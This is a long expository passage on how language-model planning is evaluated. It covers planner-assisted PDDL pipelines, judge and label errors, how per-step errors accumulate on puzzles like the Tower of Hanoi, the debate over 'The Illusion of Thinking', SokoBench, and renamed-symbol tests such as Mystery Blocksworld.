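A study by La Malfa and colleagues, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, shows how much judges, labels and settings can matter. It compares language models that write plans themselves with the same models when they can call a planner.

When a planner is used, the model first turns the task description into a structured summary and then into a PDDL domain and instance. A planner such as Fast Downward searches for a plan. The model then reads the error messages. To revise the PDDL, it chooses a specialised prompt, such as one for repairing syntax or finding missing constraints, or writes a new prompt for the case. After at most four rounds, a model translates the plan into English.

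The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems each. The first four sets come from PlanBench, and two of them use obfuscated names. The others come from NATURAL PLAN, Google's benchmark of scheduling and travel problems in everyday English.

| Problem set | GPT-5.4, plain | GPT-5.4, with planner | Gemini 3 Flash, plain | Gemini 3 Flash, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
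| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, obfuscated | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, obfuscated | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The planner raised GPT-5.4's average on PlanBench from 28% to 97.5%, while Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gained 15 points. GPT-5-mini's score also rose from 73% to 91% on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and from 26% to 69% on Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles.

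A planner solves only the problem the model writes in PDDL, so a mistake in the translation can lead to a valid plan for the wrong problem. Using a planner can also lower a model's score. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 78% without the planner and 20% with it when the corridors were 90 to 100 squares long.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that language models do well on standard planning tasks but still fail at constraint satisfaction, which means choosing values, such as times or dates, that meet a set of conditions. They classify the NATURAL PLAN tasks as constraint satisfaction, but Gemini 3 Flash's scores of 84% to 98% on those tasks don't fit their conclusion.

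### Checking the reasoning settings

The gap between the two plain models may come partly from their reasoning settings. La Malfa and colleagues do not state how much reasoning they allowed each model, and the defaults are at opposite extremes. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4* lists the default reasoning effort as "none", while Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists "high" for Gemini 3 Flash.

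If the researchers kept the defaults, they compared a model answering almost at once with one that reasoned at length. This would also help explain why the older GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5.4 on PlanBench, since OpenAI describes the "none" setting as a feature of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It fits the other results less well, since plain GPT-5.4 scored 85% on meeting planning and plain GPT-5-mini only 24%. The settings probably caused much of the gap, but only a rerun with matched settings could confirm it. Until then, the table is poor evidence that Gemini 3 Flash is the better planner.

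### Faulty labels and an unsteady judge

When La Malfa and colleagues looked into the low trip-planning scores, they found problems in NATURAL PLAN's labels. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities, so three days in one city and four in the next make a six-day trip. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted the travel day only toward the departure city, which makes the same trip seven days long. A model that counts this way can plan sensibly and still be marked wrong.

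This ambiguity may explain part of GPT-5.4's score of 5.3%, although La Malfa and colleagues describe the error only for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. A high score was still possible, since Gemini 3 Flash matched 98% of the same kind of labels.

In calendar scheduling, some problems have several correct answers but only one label. In one problem that the study reproduces, three people need to meet for an hour on Monday, and only 14:30 works. If the meeting lasted half an hour, it could start at 9:30, 12:30, 14:30, 15:00 or 16:00. Scoring against a single label would then reject four of the five correct answers. A program that checked the proposed time against the three calendars would accept all five.

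GPT-5-mini judged the answers throughout, even on PlanBench, where VAL could have checked the plans directly. To measure its consistency, La Malfa and colleagues had it mark the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. On meeting planning, the highest score for plain GPT-5.4 was 12 points above the lowest. Across the seven problem sets, this gap averaged 6.8 points for the plain model and 3.7 points with the planner.

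Some differences in the table are smaller than this. GPT-5.4 scored four points lower on meeting planning with the planner than without it, but a gap that small is not evidence that the planner did harm. The rise from 21% to 90% on Depots is far too large to come from inconsistent judging. However, repeated marking can detect only inconsistency. A judge that rejected every valid plan that differed from the label would be wrong in the same way each time, so its range would be zero.

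La Malfa and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge may be unable to solve the task it is marking, unless it has proved better than the model it judges. They suggest asking for answers in a fixed format that a program can test.

### Repeated attempts

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

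1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a valid plan, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one. The user also needs a validator to identify it. An average over several runs instead measures how often a single attempt succeeds. La Malfa and colleagues report averages, so their three runs did not give the models extra chances.

Katz and colleagues accept that generating plans until one passes can work when the model often produces valid plans, but they doubt that it works in general, because valid plans can become extremely rare as problems grow. If a model gets each action right 90% of the time and any error invalidates the plan, a 100-action plan would take about 38,000 attempts on average. Success after a few attempts may also mean that the problem resembles something in the training data. They therefore ask researchers to report the number of attempts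 allowed and the share that passed.

Coverage is also not directly comparable between a model that gets feedback during an attempt and one that generates plans directly, which has to write the whole plan without seeing any results. Goebel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), for example, run a language model inside a PDDL simulator, where it takes one action at a time, sees the resulting state and can reset and try again.

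### Problems with no solution

Most planning benchmarks contain only solvable problems, so a model never gains by answering that no plan exists. These benchmarks can't distinguish a model that recognises an impossible problem from one that writes a plan for everything. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* found that o1-preview often wrote plans for impossible problems.

An unsolvable problem can be easy to make. If the goal of the four-block problem also required red to be on orange, no plan could reach it, because red and orange would each have to be on top of the other. A validator isn't enough to mark the answer, because it can reject any proposed plan but can't confirm that no plan exists. To establish that, testers can build in a contradiction like this one or, in a small domain, have a program search every reachable state.

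Benchmarks that include unsolvable problems need to score them separately from solvable ones. A model that always answered "no plan exists" would get every unsolvable problem right and every solvable one wrong.

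## What makes a planning problem hard for a language model

The strongest language models now solve nearly all of PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems. To find where a model fails, testers make the problems bigger, usually by raising one number such as the count of blocks, and plot the share of problems solved against that number. A falling curve shows that bigger problems are harder for the model, but not why, because extra blocks can make a problem harder in several ways.

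### Four kinds of difficulty

A planning problem may have many objects, need a long plan, require a large search with dead ends, or involve a lot of state to track. It can be large in one of these respects and small in the others.

A Blocksworld problem can have many objects and still need no search. The recipe from the previous section (put every block on the table, then build) moves each block at most twice. A problem with 100 blocks therefore needs at most 200 moves, or 400 actions, because each move takes two actions, lifting the block and putting it down. Katz and colleagues call such a recipe a generalised policy, and they warn against drawing conclusions about planning in general from problems that have one.

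Search matters again when the plan must be as short as possible. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. A and C are in each other's way, so one of them, it doesn't matter which, has to go on the table first. In a large problem many such conflicts can overlap, and choosing which blocks to set aside so that the plan is as short as possible is NP-hard. But if the goal fixes every block's position, it is easy to find a plan with at most twice the minimum number of moves. A solver can leave alone any block that is already in place if everything beneath it is too. Every other block has to move at least once, and the recipe moves it at most twice.

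The Tower of Hanoi has few objects but needs a very long plan. The solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 in total. The solver can find which disk to move simply by writing the move's number in binary and counting places from the right until it reaches a 1. Move 12 is 1100, which has its first 1 in third place, so the third-smallest disk moves.

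The puzzle Checker Jumping has dead ends. A row of *n* red checkers and a row of *n* blue ones face each other across an empty cell and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but it can't move backward. With two checkers on each side, sliding both red ones forward leaves no legal move, so a solver without a rule for choosing moves has to look ahead to avoid getting stuck.

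In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, and repeating these steps will get even 100 pairs across. A boat that holds only two makes the puzzle hard with just three pairs, because each crossing must be chosen carefully to avoid breaking the rule.

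| Problem | Moves | Search for a valid plan | State to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 100 blocks | Up to 200 | None, with the recipe | What each block stands on |
| Tower of Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | None, with the rule | The peg of each disk |
| Checker Jumping, 10 per side | 120 | Dead ends, unless the solver knows the rule | 21 cells |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for two | 11 | Few safe choices at each crossing | The bank of each person |
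| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for four | 197 | None, with the repeated pattern | The number of pairs on each bank |

### How small errors add up

A longer plan gives a model more chances to make a mistake. As in the previous section's calculation for 100 actions, if each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error makes the plan fail, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, this is about 0.85 for 16 steps, the most that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems need, and about 0.13 for 200 steps.

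By the same formula, the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of finishing 693.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
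| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The 99% column appears to collapse suddenly when plotted against the number of disks, although the model in this example is no worse at the last move than at the first.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how many steps models can carry out when they have nothing to plan. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words and had to add up the numbers for a list of words. GPT-5 stayed at or above 80% accuracy for lists of up to 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet for 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply one error in about 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that a test of single steps would barely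 detect.

In practice, errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues also ran the task over many turns and replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect. The effect can't cause a model's first mistake, so it doesn't change the result in tasks where a single mistake means failure, but it makes recovery less likely in tasks that allow it.

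Errors can also cluster on particular steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy for two puzzles and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt that contained only the current state. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. In Checker Jumping, most steps were nearly free of errors, but o4-mini failed more than half the time on a few steps once there were 12 checkers on each side, and GPT-5.2 did the same at 15.

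A few such steps are enough to make the *p*ⁿ estimate inaccurate. Suppose a model gets 99 steps of a plan right every time and one step right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 99.4%, so the formula predicts 55% success, but the model actually succeeds 40% of the time. Taking the majority answer from several attempts corrects random slips but makes this kind of error worse. The hard steps in Checker Jumping mostly came from difficulty keeping track of the state. When a red checker joined a long row of red checkers, o4-mini often wrote the new row one checker short.

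Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent-error formula fitted their data poorly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier text, build up until they push the model to a wrong token. In the case where errors can go in two directions, their formula for accuracy at length *c* reduces to

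1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* is a noise level that depends on the model and the prompt. This curve stays flat for longer than *p*ⁿ and then drops faster. At the length where accuracy is 63%, halving the length raises it to 98% and doubling the length lowers it to 22%. Under *p*ⁿ the figures would be 80% and 40%. The general formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and three models, but it failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has two adjustable numbers for each curve, so a good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism.

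### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The paper used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and a version of Blocksworld with only three stacks, where there isn't room to put every block on the table. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, compared DeepSeek R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and also tested o3-mini. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, and simulators checked every move.

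On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead, and on large ones both scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their 64,000-token limit.

The collapse came at very different plan lengths. It began at about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi (255 moves), but at four checkers per side in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but typically broke a rule by the fourth crossing in River Crossing. Neither plan length nor the number of states can explain this difference. In River Crossing, six people and a boat can be on two banks in at most 128 ways, while in Hanoi, eight disks can be on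 three pegs in 6,561 ways. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions in training.

When the prompt also included a solution algorithm, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a procedure. The evidence is weaker for Checker Jumping because the supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so a model that followed it would still have had to explore the dead ends.

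*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, is the best-known reply to the Apple paper. It makes three main objections. First, long Hanoi solutions may exceed a model's output limit, and one model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the Apple team tested such cases and counted them as failures. Third, when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

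The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases from a revised version. But it doesn't explain the failures at three pairs. Lawsen also says that models lost marks for recognising that puzzles were impossible, but gives no example of a model recognising this. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, o1-preview often wrote plans for impossible problems.

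The argument from output limits is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and he concedes that the collapse came at well under 12. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge their limits. But if a model only stopped early, the moves it did write would be correct, and Shojaee and colleagues found that in the eight-disk puzzle the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

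The program shows that a model knows the algorithm, but the model may have recalled the code, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Lawsen also ran too few trials for firm figures. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Both sides may be right, because knowing a procedure and executing it a thousand times without error are different abilities.

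Lawsen also objects that the Blocksworld prompt asked for a minimum sequence of moves, which is a much harder task than the one the simulator checked. The revised paper's prompt drops the word "minimum". The fast method he cites for finding nearly shortest plans assumes unlimited room on the table, so it doesn't apply to three stacks.

#### The test without sampling

Language models normally choose each token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Some critics argued that a long answer gives this process many chances to pick a bad token. Shojaee and colleagues therefore reran DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, which makes it always choose the likeliest token. It did no better, failing at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling, and at four blocks in Blocksworld, where it had scored 44.1%.

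This makes random token choice an unlikely cause of the collapse, but accumulated errors could still cause it. If a model's most likely token is sometimes wrong, the model will make more mistakes in a longer answer. A model also gives essentially the same answer every time at temperature zero, so with one puzzle per size, a complete failure may come from a single bad answer.

R1's scores with sampling are compatible with a constant error rate per move. Its score of 18.2% at eight disks, which takes 255 moves, implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At nine disks, the same accuracy would give a score of about 3%, and a batch of 25 answers would contain no correct ones about 40% of the time, so R1's score of zero there is unsurprising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits a constant error rate less well. It sometimes made a mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. If its error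 rate were constant, its first mistake would come at about the same move on average in both puzzles, so its accuracy per move seems to have changed with the size of the puzzle.

#### The reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue had trouble from four disks, often moving back and forth without end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise puts the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 at seven or eight disks, and reports no answers that were cut off. Together these results are strong evidence against output limits as the main cause. Accumulated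 errors remain a possible explanation, because a solution in stages still fails if any stage does.

On solvable River Crossing problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, with which the models the Apple team tested had failed at three pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings are safe. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle, since 100 pairs with a four-person boat were easier than five with a three-person boat.

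Later work on the Tower of Hanoi also suggests that models fail because they make errors in execution, rather than because they can't find the plan. Raju and Netrapalli gave models the binary rule, labelled the disks in random order to prevent recall, and still saw accuracy fall as the number of moves grew. By contrast, Pushkin and Abbé describe how Elliot Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step Hanoi solution without an error by asking for one move at a time and taking votes. That result depends on a program that splits up the work, so it doesn't show that a model could write the whole plan alone.

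### SokoBench and the single corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests long plans that require almost no decisions. It is based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Solving the game in general is PSPACE-complete, but SokoBench reduces it to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

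The 80 maps are corridors 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five, with each length appearing in four orientations. A longer corridor needs roughly one more move for each extra square but is otherwise no harder. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, attempted each map eight times. An answer counted only if it matched the solution exactly, so one move too many or too few was a failure.

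Accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and it was close to zero in the longest corridors. An exception was GPT-5-mini, which did unusually well at a length of about 50. Monti and colleagues tentatively attributed this to memorisation. Unlike the models in the Apple study, these three did not write less as the problems grew. In long corridors they often repeated the same step in their reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

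Monti and colleagues think the main cause is miscounting. The model receives the map as rows of text characters and has to count the squares. If it has a small chance of miscounting at each square, its chance of getting the total right shrinks exponentially with length, as in the *p*ⁿ model.

A second experiment supports this. GPT-5-mini described each map in PDDL, using a correct domain file, and a classical planner then found the plan. The planner doesn't make counting errors, yet accuracy improved only modestly. The 320 runs produced only seven syntax errors, and most failures came from valid PDDL that described the wrong corridor. Vertical corridors, in which every square is on a new line of text, were harder than horizontal ones. Turning a corridor doesn't change the planning problem, so the difference must come from how the model reads the map.

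SokoBench therefore isolates counting and simple state tracking, and shows little about search. The preprint described the decline as a sign of a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". The abstract of Monti and colleagues' journal version instead attributes it to errors that accumulate when a model writes its answer in one pass. The experiments support the later explanation better. The limit of 25 moves also depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, without tools, solved most of the far longer corridors in La Malfa and colleagues' tests.

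### What a curve of accuracy against size can diagnose

This kind of curve shows how large a problem a model can handle under given settings, and it allows a fair comparison of two models on the same puzzle. It can't show why a model fails, because slips in execution, a search that runs into dead ends and a lack of similar training examples can all produce the same shape.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) try to infer more from the shape of the accuracy curve. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain size, which differed from puzzle to puzzle. They argue that accuracy should decline gradually if a model is using a real algorithm, so a sharp drop is a sign of pattern matching. But the *p*ⁿ formula, which they also use,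 predicts a sharp drop in the Tower of Hanoi for a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional mistakes. They define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy drops fastest. Any falling curve has such a point, so finding one is not evidence that the way the model works has changed.

Plotting the logarithm of accuracy against the number of moves can show whether the error rate changes with length or size. If the error rate is constant and errors are independent, the plot is a straight line, because ln(*p*ⁿ) = *n* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of getting a move right. A bend means that the error rate changes. Finding the cause takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues varied the boat and the number of pairs separately, and Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy and scored the choice of move separately from the update of the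 state. To test for recall, researchers can keep a problem's structure fixed and rename everything in it.

The problem size at which models fail has grown considerably since 2025. The Apple team's models failed at Checker Jumping when the solution took 24 moves. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved it 80% of the time at 323 moves, although Pushkin and Abbé gave it the strategy and used a program that made it look several steps ahead and vote on disputed moves. Newer models still struggle with long tasks. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), where agents carry out simulated scientific investigations, GPT-6.1 Sol solved most of the short tasks but only 8 of 14 investigations with eight stages, while a scripted solver completed 13. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 32 times on even longer investigations, each time after using its whole budget. In 29 of those runs it had not filled its notebook, and in the other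 three it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of its context.

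## Telling reasoning from recall with renamed symbols and new problems

A language model can solve a planning problem by working out which actions lead to the goal, or by adapting a plan for a similar problem from its training data. Blocksworld has appeared in AI textbooks for decades, so solutions to it have had many chances to end up in training data. Researchers use two main methods to tell reasoning from recall. One is obfuscation, which keeps a problem's structure but changes all its names. The other is to generate new problems whose solutions can't be in the training data.

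### The four-block problem in disguise

In the four-block problem, red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. PlanBench's disguised domain, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated English words. If red, blue, orange and yellow become objects a, b, c and d, the problem reads like this:

> Object a craves object b, and object d craves object c. Province object a, province object d, planet object b, planet object c, harmony. The goal is that object c craves object a.

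"Craves" stands for "is on top of", "province" for "is clear", "planet" for "is on the table" and "harmony" for an empty hand. The prompt gives only the rules, without these meanings. For example, attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony, and it makes all three false and "pain" true.

A second kind of disguise uses random strings instead of words. The table shows the same four-action plan in all three versions.

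| Plain Blocksworld | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| unstack yellow from orange | feast object d from object c | wio5amhq7814n006 object_3 object_2 |
| put down yellow | succumb object d | kip9uw781pv62umn object_3 |
| pick up orange | attack object c | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 |
| stack orange on red | overcome object c from object a | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_0 |

The misleading words have associations that don't fit the rules. Attacking an object causes pain, as the word suggests, but so does feasting on it. Both *feast* and *overcome* take "from", although *feast* lifts an object off another and *overcome* puts it on top. Random strings have no such associations, but a model has to keep them apart and copy them exactly.

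Valmeekam and colleagues note that Drew McDermott, one of the designers of PDDL, introduced disguised domains at the 1998 planning competition to check that the entrants were general planners.

### What a lower score can prove

The argument for testing with obfuscated problems goes as follows:

1. Renaming doesn't change a problem's structure, so the same plans solve it.
2. A classical planner therefore does equally well on both versions.
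3. A model that reasons from the stated rules should do equally well too, so a model whose score falls was relying on the names.

Renaming preserves a problem's structure as long as each name gets its own replacement throughout. This is easy to ensure in PDDL, but PlanBench's English prompts differ in more than names. The plain prompt explains everyday rules, such as that a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, while the Mystery prompt lists the facts each action needs, adds and removes. This change of style could account for some of the difference in scores. The PDDL versions avoid this problem, but GPT-4 still did worse when the names were disguised. In Valmeekam and colleagues' 2023 tests without a solved example, it solved 106 of 600 plain problems in PDDL but only 3 of the disguised ones.

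Planners perform equally well on the original and renamed problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran Fast Downward on 600 problems in plain, misleading and random versions, and it solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each. But planners are built to treat names as arbitrary labels, so their results don't show that every system that reasons must perform equally well whatever the names are.

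A lower score on renamed problems shows that the original names helped the model. Familiar names may prompt the model to retrieve a known plan, which is recall in the strict sense. They may also prompt it to use everyday knowledge, such as that a block under another one isn't free to move, or make the rules easier to read. Valmeekam and colleagues relied mainly on this drop to conclude that GPT-4 was pattern matching, but the drop alone doesn't show which of these effects caused it.

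An unchanged score doesn't prove that a model reasons either. The model may recognise the renamed problem as Blocksworld and use a method it learned in training. PlanBench's misleading words have also been public for years, so the renamed version itself may be in the training data. Valmeekam and colleagues guarded against this by creating new random strings for their 2024 tests.

### Ordinary models before o1

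In 2024, no ordinary language model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows the percentage of 600 problems that five of the models solved in Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Plain, one example | Mystery, one example | Plain, no example | Mystery, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.7 | 3.2 | 54.8 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.2 | 1.3 | 59.3 | 0 |
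| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.3 | 3.5 | 62.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 0.8 | 35.5 | 0 |

GPT-4 scored highest on the Mystery problems when given an example, although three other models beat it on the plain ones. Giving an example raised the Mystery scores slightly, perhaps because some problems, like the four-block one, have the same plan as the example but with different objects.

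In the 2023 tests with one example, GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading words and 12 with random strings. This suggests that the misleading associations weren't the main obstacle, because removing them didn't help. An example that tracked the state after every action raised GPT-4's score with misleading words to 9%.

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a prompt that translated each misleading word into the language of blocks and suggested solving the problem in those terms, then translating the plan back. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. With perfect translation, it should have scored about 35%, as it did on the plain problems. Not knowing what the words meant was therefore not the main obstacle. But using the key adds two steps, translating the problem and translating the plan back, and a mistake in either makes the answer wrong.

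The choice of words can also cause problems unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no Mystery score because its safety filter blocked every answer, presumably in response to words such as "attack" and "pain".

Later models did far better. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 52.8% of the same Mystery problems in 2024, and Gemini 3 Flash has since solved 97% of a sample of obfuscated Blocksworld problems.

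### Renaming part of the vocabulary

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave 40 Blocksworld problems in PDDL to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. They replaced the action and fact names with meaningless ones in stages, from none of the names to all of them. The model saw no solved examples and could write up to 2,048 tokens. A program checked that each plan used only names from the renamed domain, translated it back into the original names and executed it.

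| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with all names replaced. It attempted a plan every time, and the extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions didn't hold. A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, but its true size is very uncertain. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% range of about 6 to 49 points. The small rise at the end could easily be chance.

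Debnath and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of names from a problem's structural difficulty, which they define as the length of its shortest plan. Renaming leaves this length unchanged. They also tried to estimate it without solving the problem, and a classical heuristic called *h*_add worked best. For each missing goal fact, it finds the earliest step at which the fact could become true if actions had no delete effects, then adds up the step numbers.

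The four-block problem has one missing goal fact, orange on red. Lifting yellow clears orange at step 1. The hand still counts as empty, so it can lift orange at step 2 and stack it on red at step 3. This gives *h*_add = 3, one step fewer than the shortest real plan.

Across three domains, ranking problems by *h*_add gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the length of their shortest plan. The average rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means a perfect match. Ranking by number of objects gave 0.66, and a neural network the team designed for the purpose gave 0.40. Like plan length, *h*_add doesn't depend on names, so it can't predict how much a model's performance will drop when they change. Plan length also captures only part of a problem's structural difficulty, as River Crossing shows.

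The renaming result is limited evidence because it covers one domain and one model from 2024, and the problems were easy. In the pool of solved Blocksworld problems, the median shortest plan had four actions and the longest had ten.

A separate test in the same paper shows how much the choice of problems matters. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of 40 plain Blocksworld problems and 35% of 40 Mystery ones. The two sets contained different problems, not renamed copies, so the result doesn't contradict the main experiment. But the gap between this 30% on plain Blocksworld and the 67.5% in the main experiment is larger than the effect of renaming. Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for the better score on the Mystery set. The smaller Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 40% on plain problems to zero on Mystery ones, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 40% to 27.5%.

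Their paper opens with the outdated claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL benchmarks, though they tested no such models. The paper cites PlanBench, where even GPT-4 did far better on plain Blocksworld, and *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* reports substantial progress since then on newly generated tasks.

### Are strange names just harder to read?

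Katz and colleagues, in their paper on research standards, doubt that disguised domains can test language models reliably, because uninformative or misleading names may confuse a model and lower its score. A planner handles `wio5amhq7814n006` as easily as `unstack`, but a language model learned from text in which words have meanings, and it has to reproduce the string exactly from several tokens. Some of the malformed actions in Debnath and colleagues' experiment may have been copying errors.

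The prompt states every rule, so a system that reasons from the rules has everything it needs, but its score still depends on how well it reads the prompt as well as how well it plans.

Huang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2-7B help separate reasoning from recall. One version of the model followed the rules of two new domains with ordinary names, but never reached a goal in them. On Blocksworld and Logistics with renamed symbols, no version wrote an executable plan, although training had included thousands of problems with the same structure. The model often repeated actions from its training domains and ignored the rules in the prompt.

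The strange names made this small model fail before it started planning. A low score on disguised problems is better evidence of poor planning if the model shows that it can follow the disguised rules, for example by correctly predicting the result of a given sequence of actions.

Human results on Mystery Blocksworld would also help, but the only human results are for plain Blocksworld. In Valmeekam and colleagues' 2023 study, 39 of 50 people wrote a valid plan for a randomly chosen problem, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although participants had not been asked for the shortest plan. If people also did much worse on Mystery Blocksworld, a similar drop in a model would not show that it lacks an ability people have.

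### Game of 24 and Countdown

Solutions to many standard planning problems are available online. Katz and colleagues cite a 2025 contamination study by Hu and colleagues, which found that frontier models had memorised PDDL. The risk of contamination is greatest when a benchmark takes its problems directly from a website.

In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four numbers into 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. In planning terms, the state is the list of remaining numbers, and each action replaces two of them with the result of combining them.

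Researchers used this game to test Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the best. They reported that GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles with this method. The puzzles were scraped from a public website.

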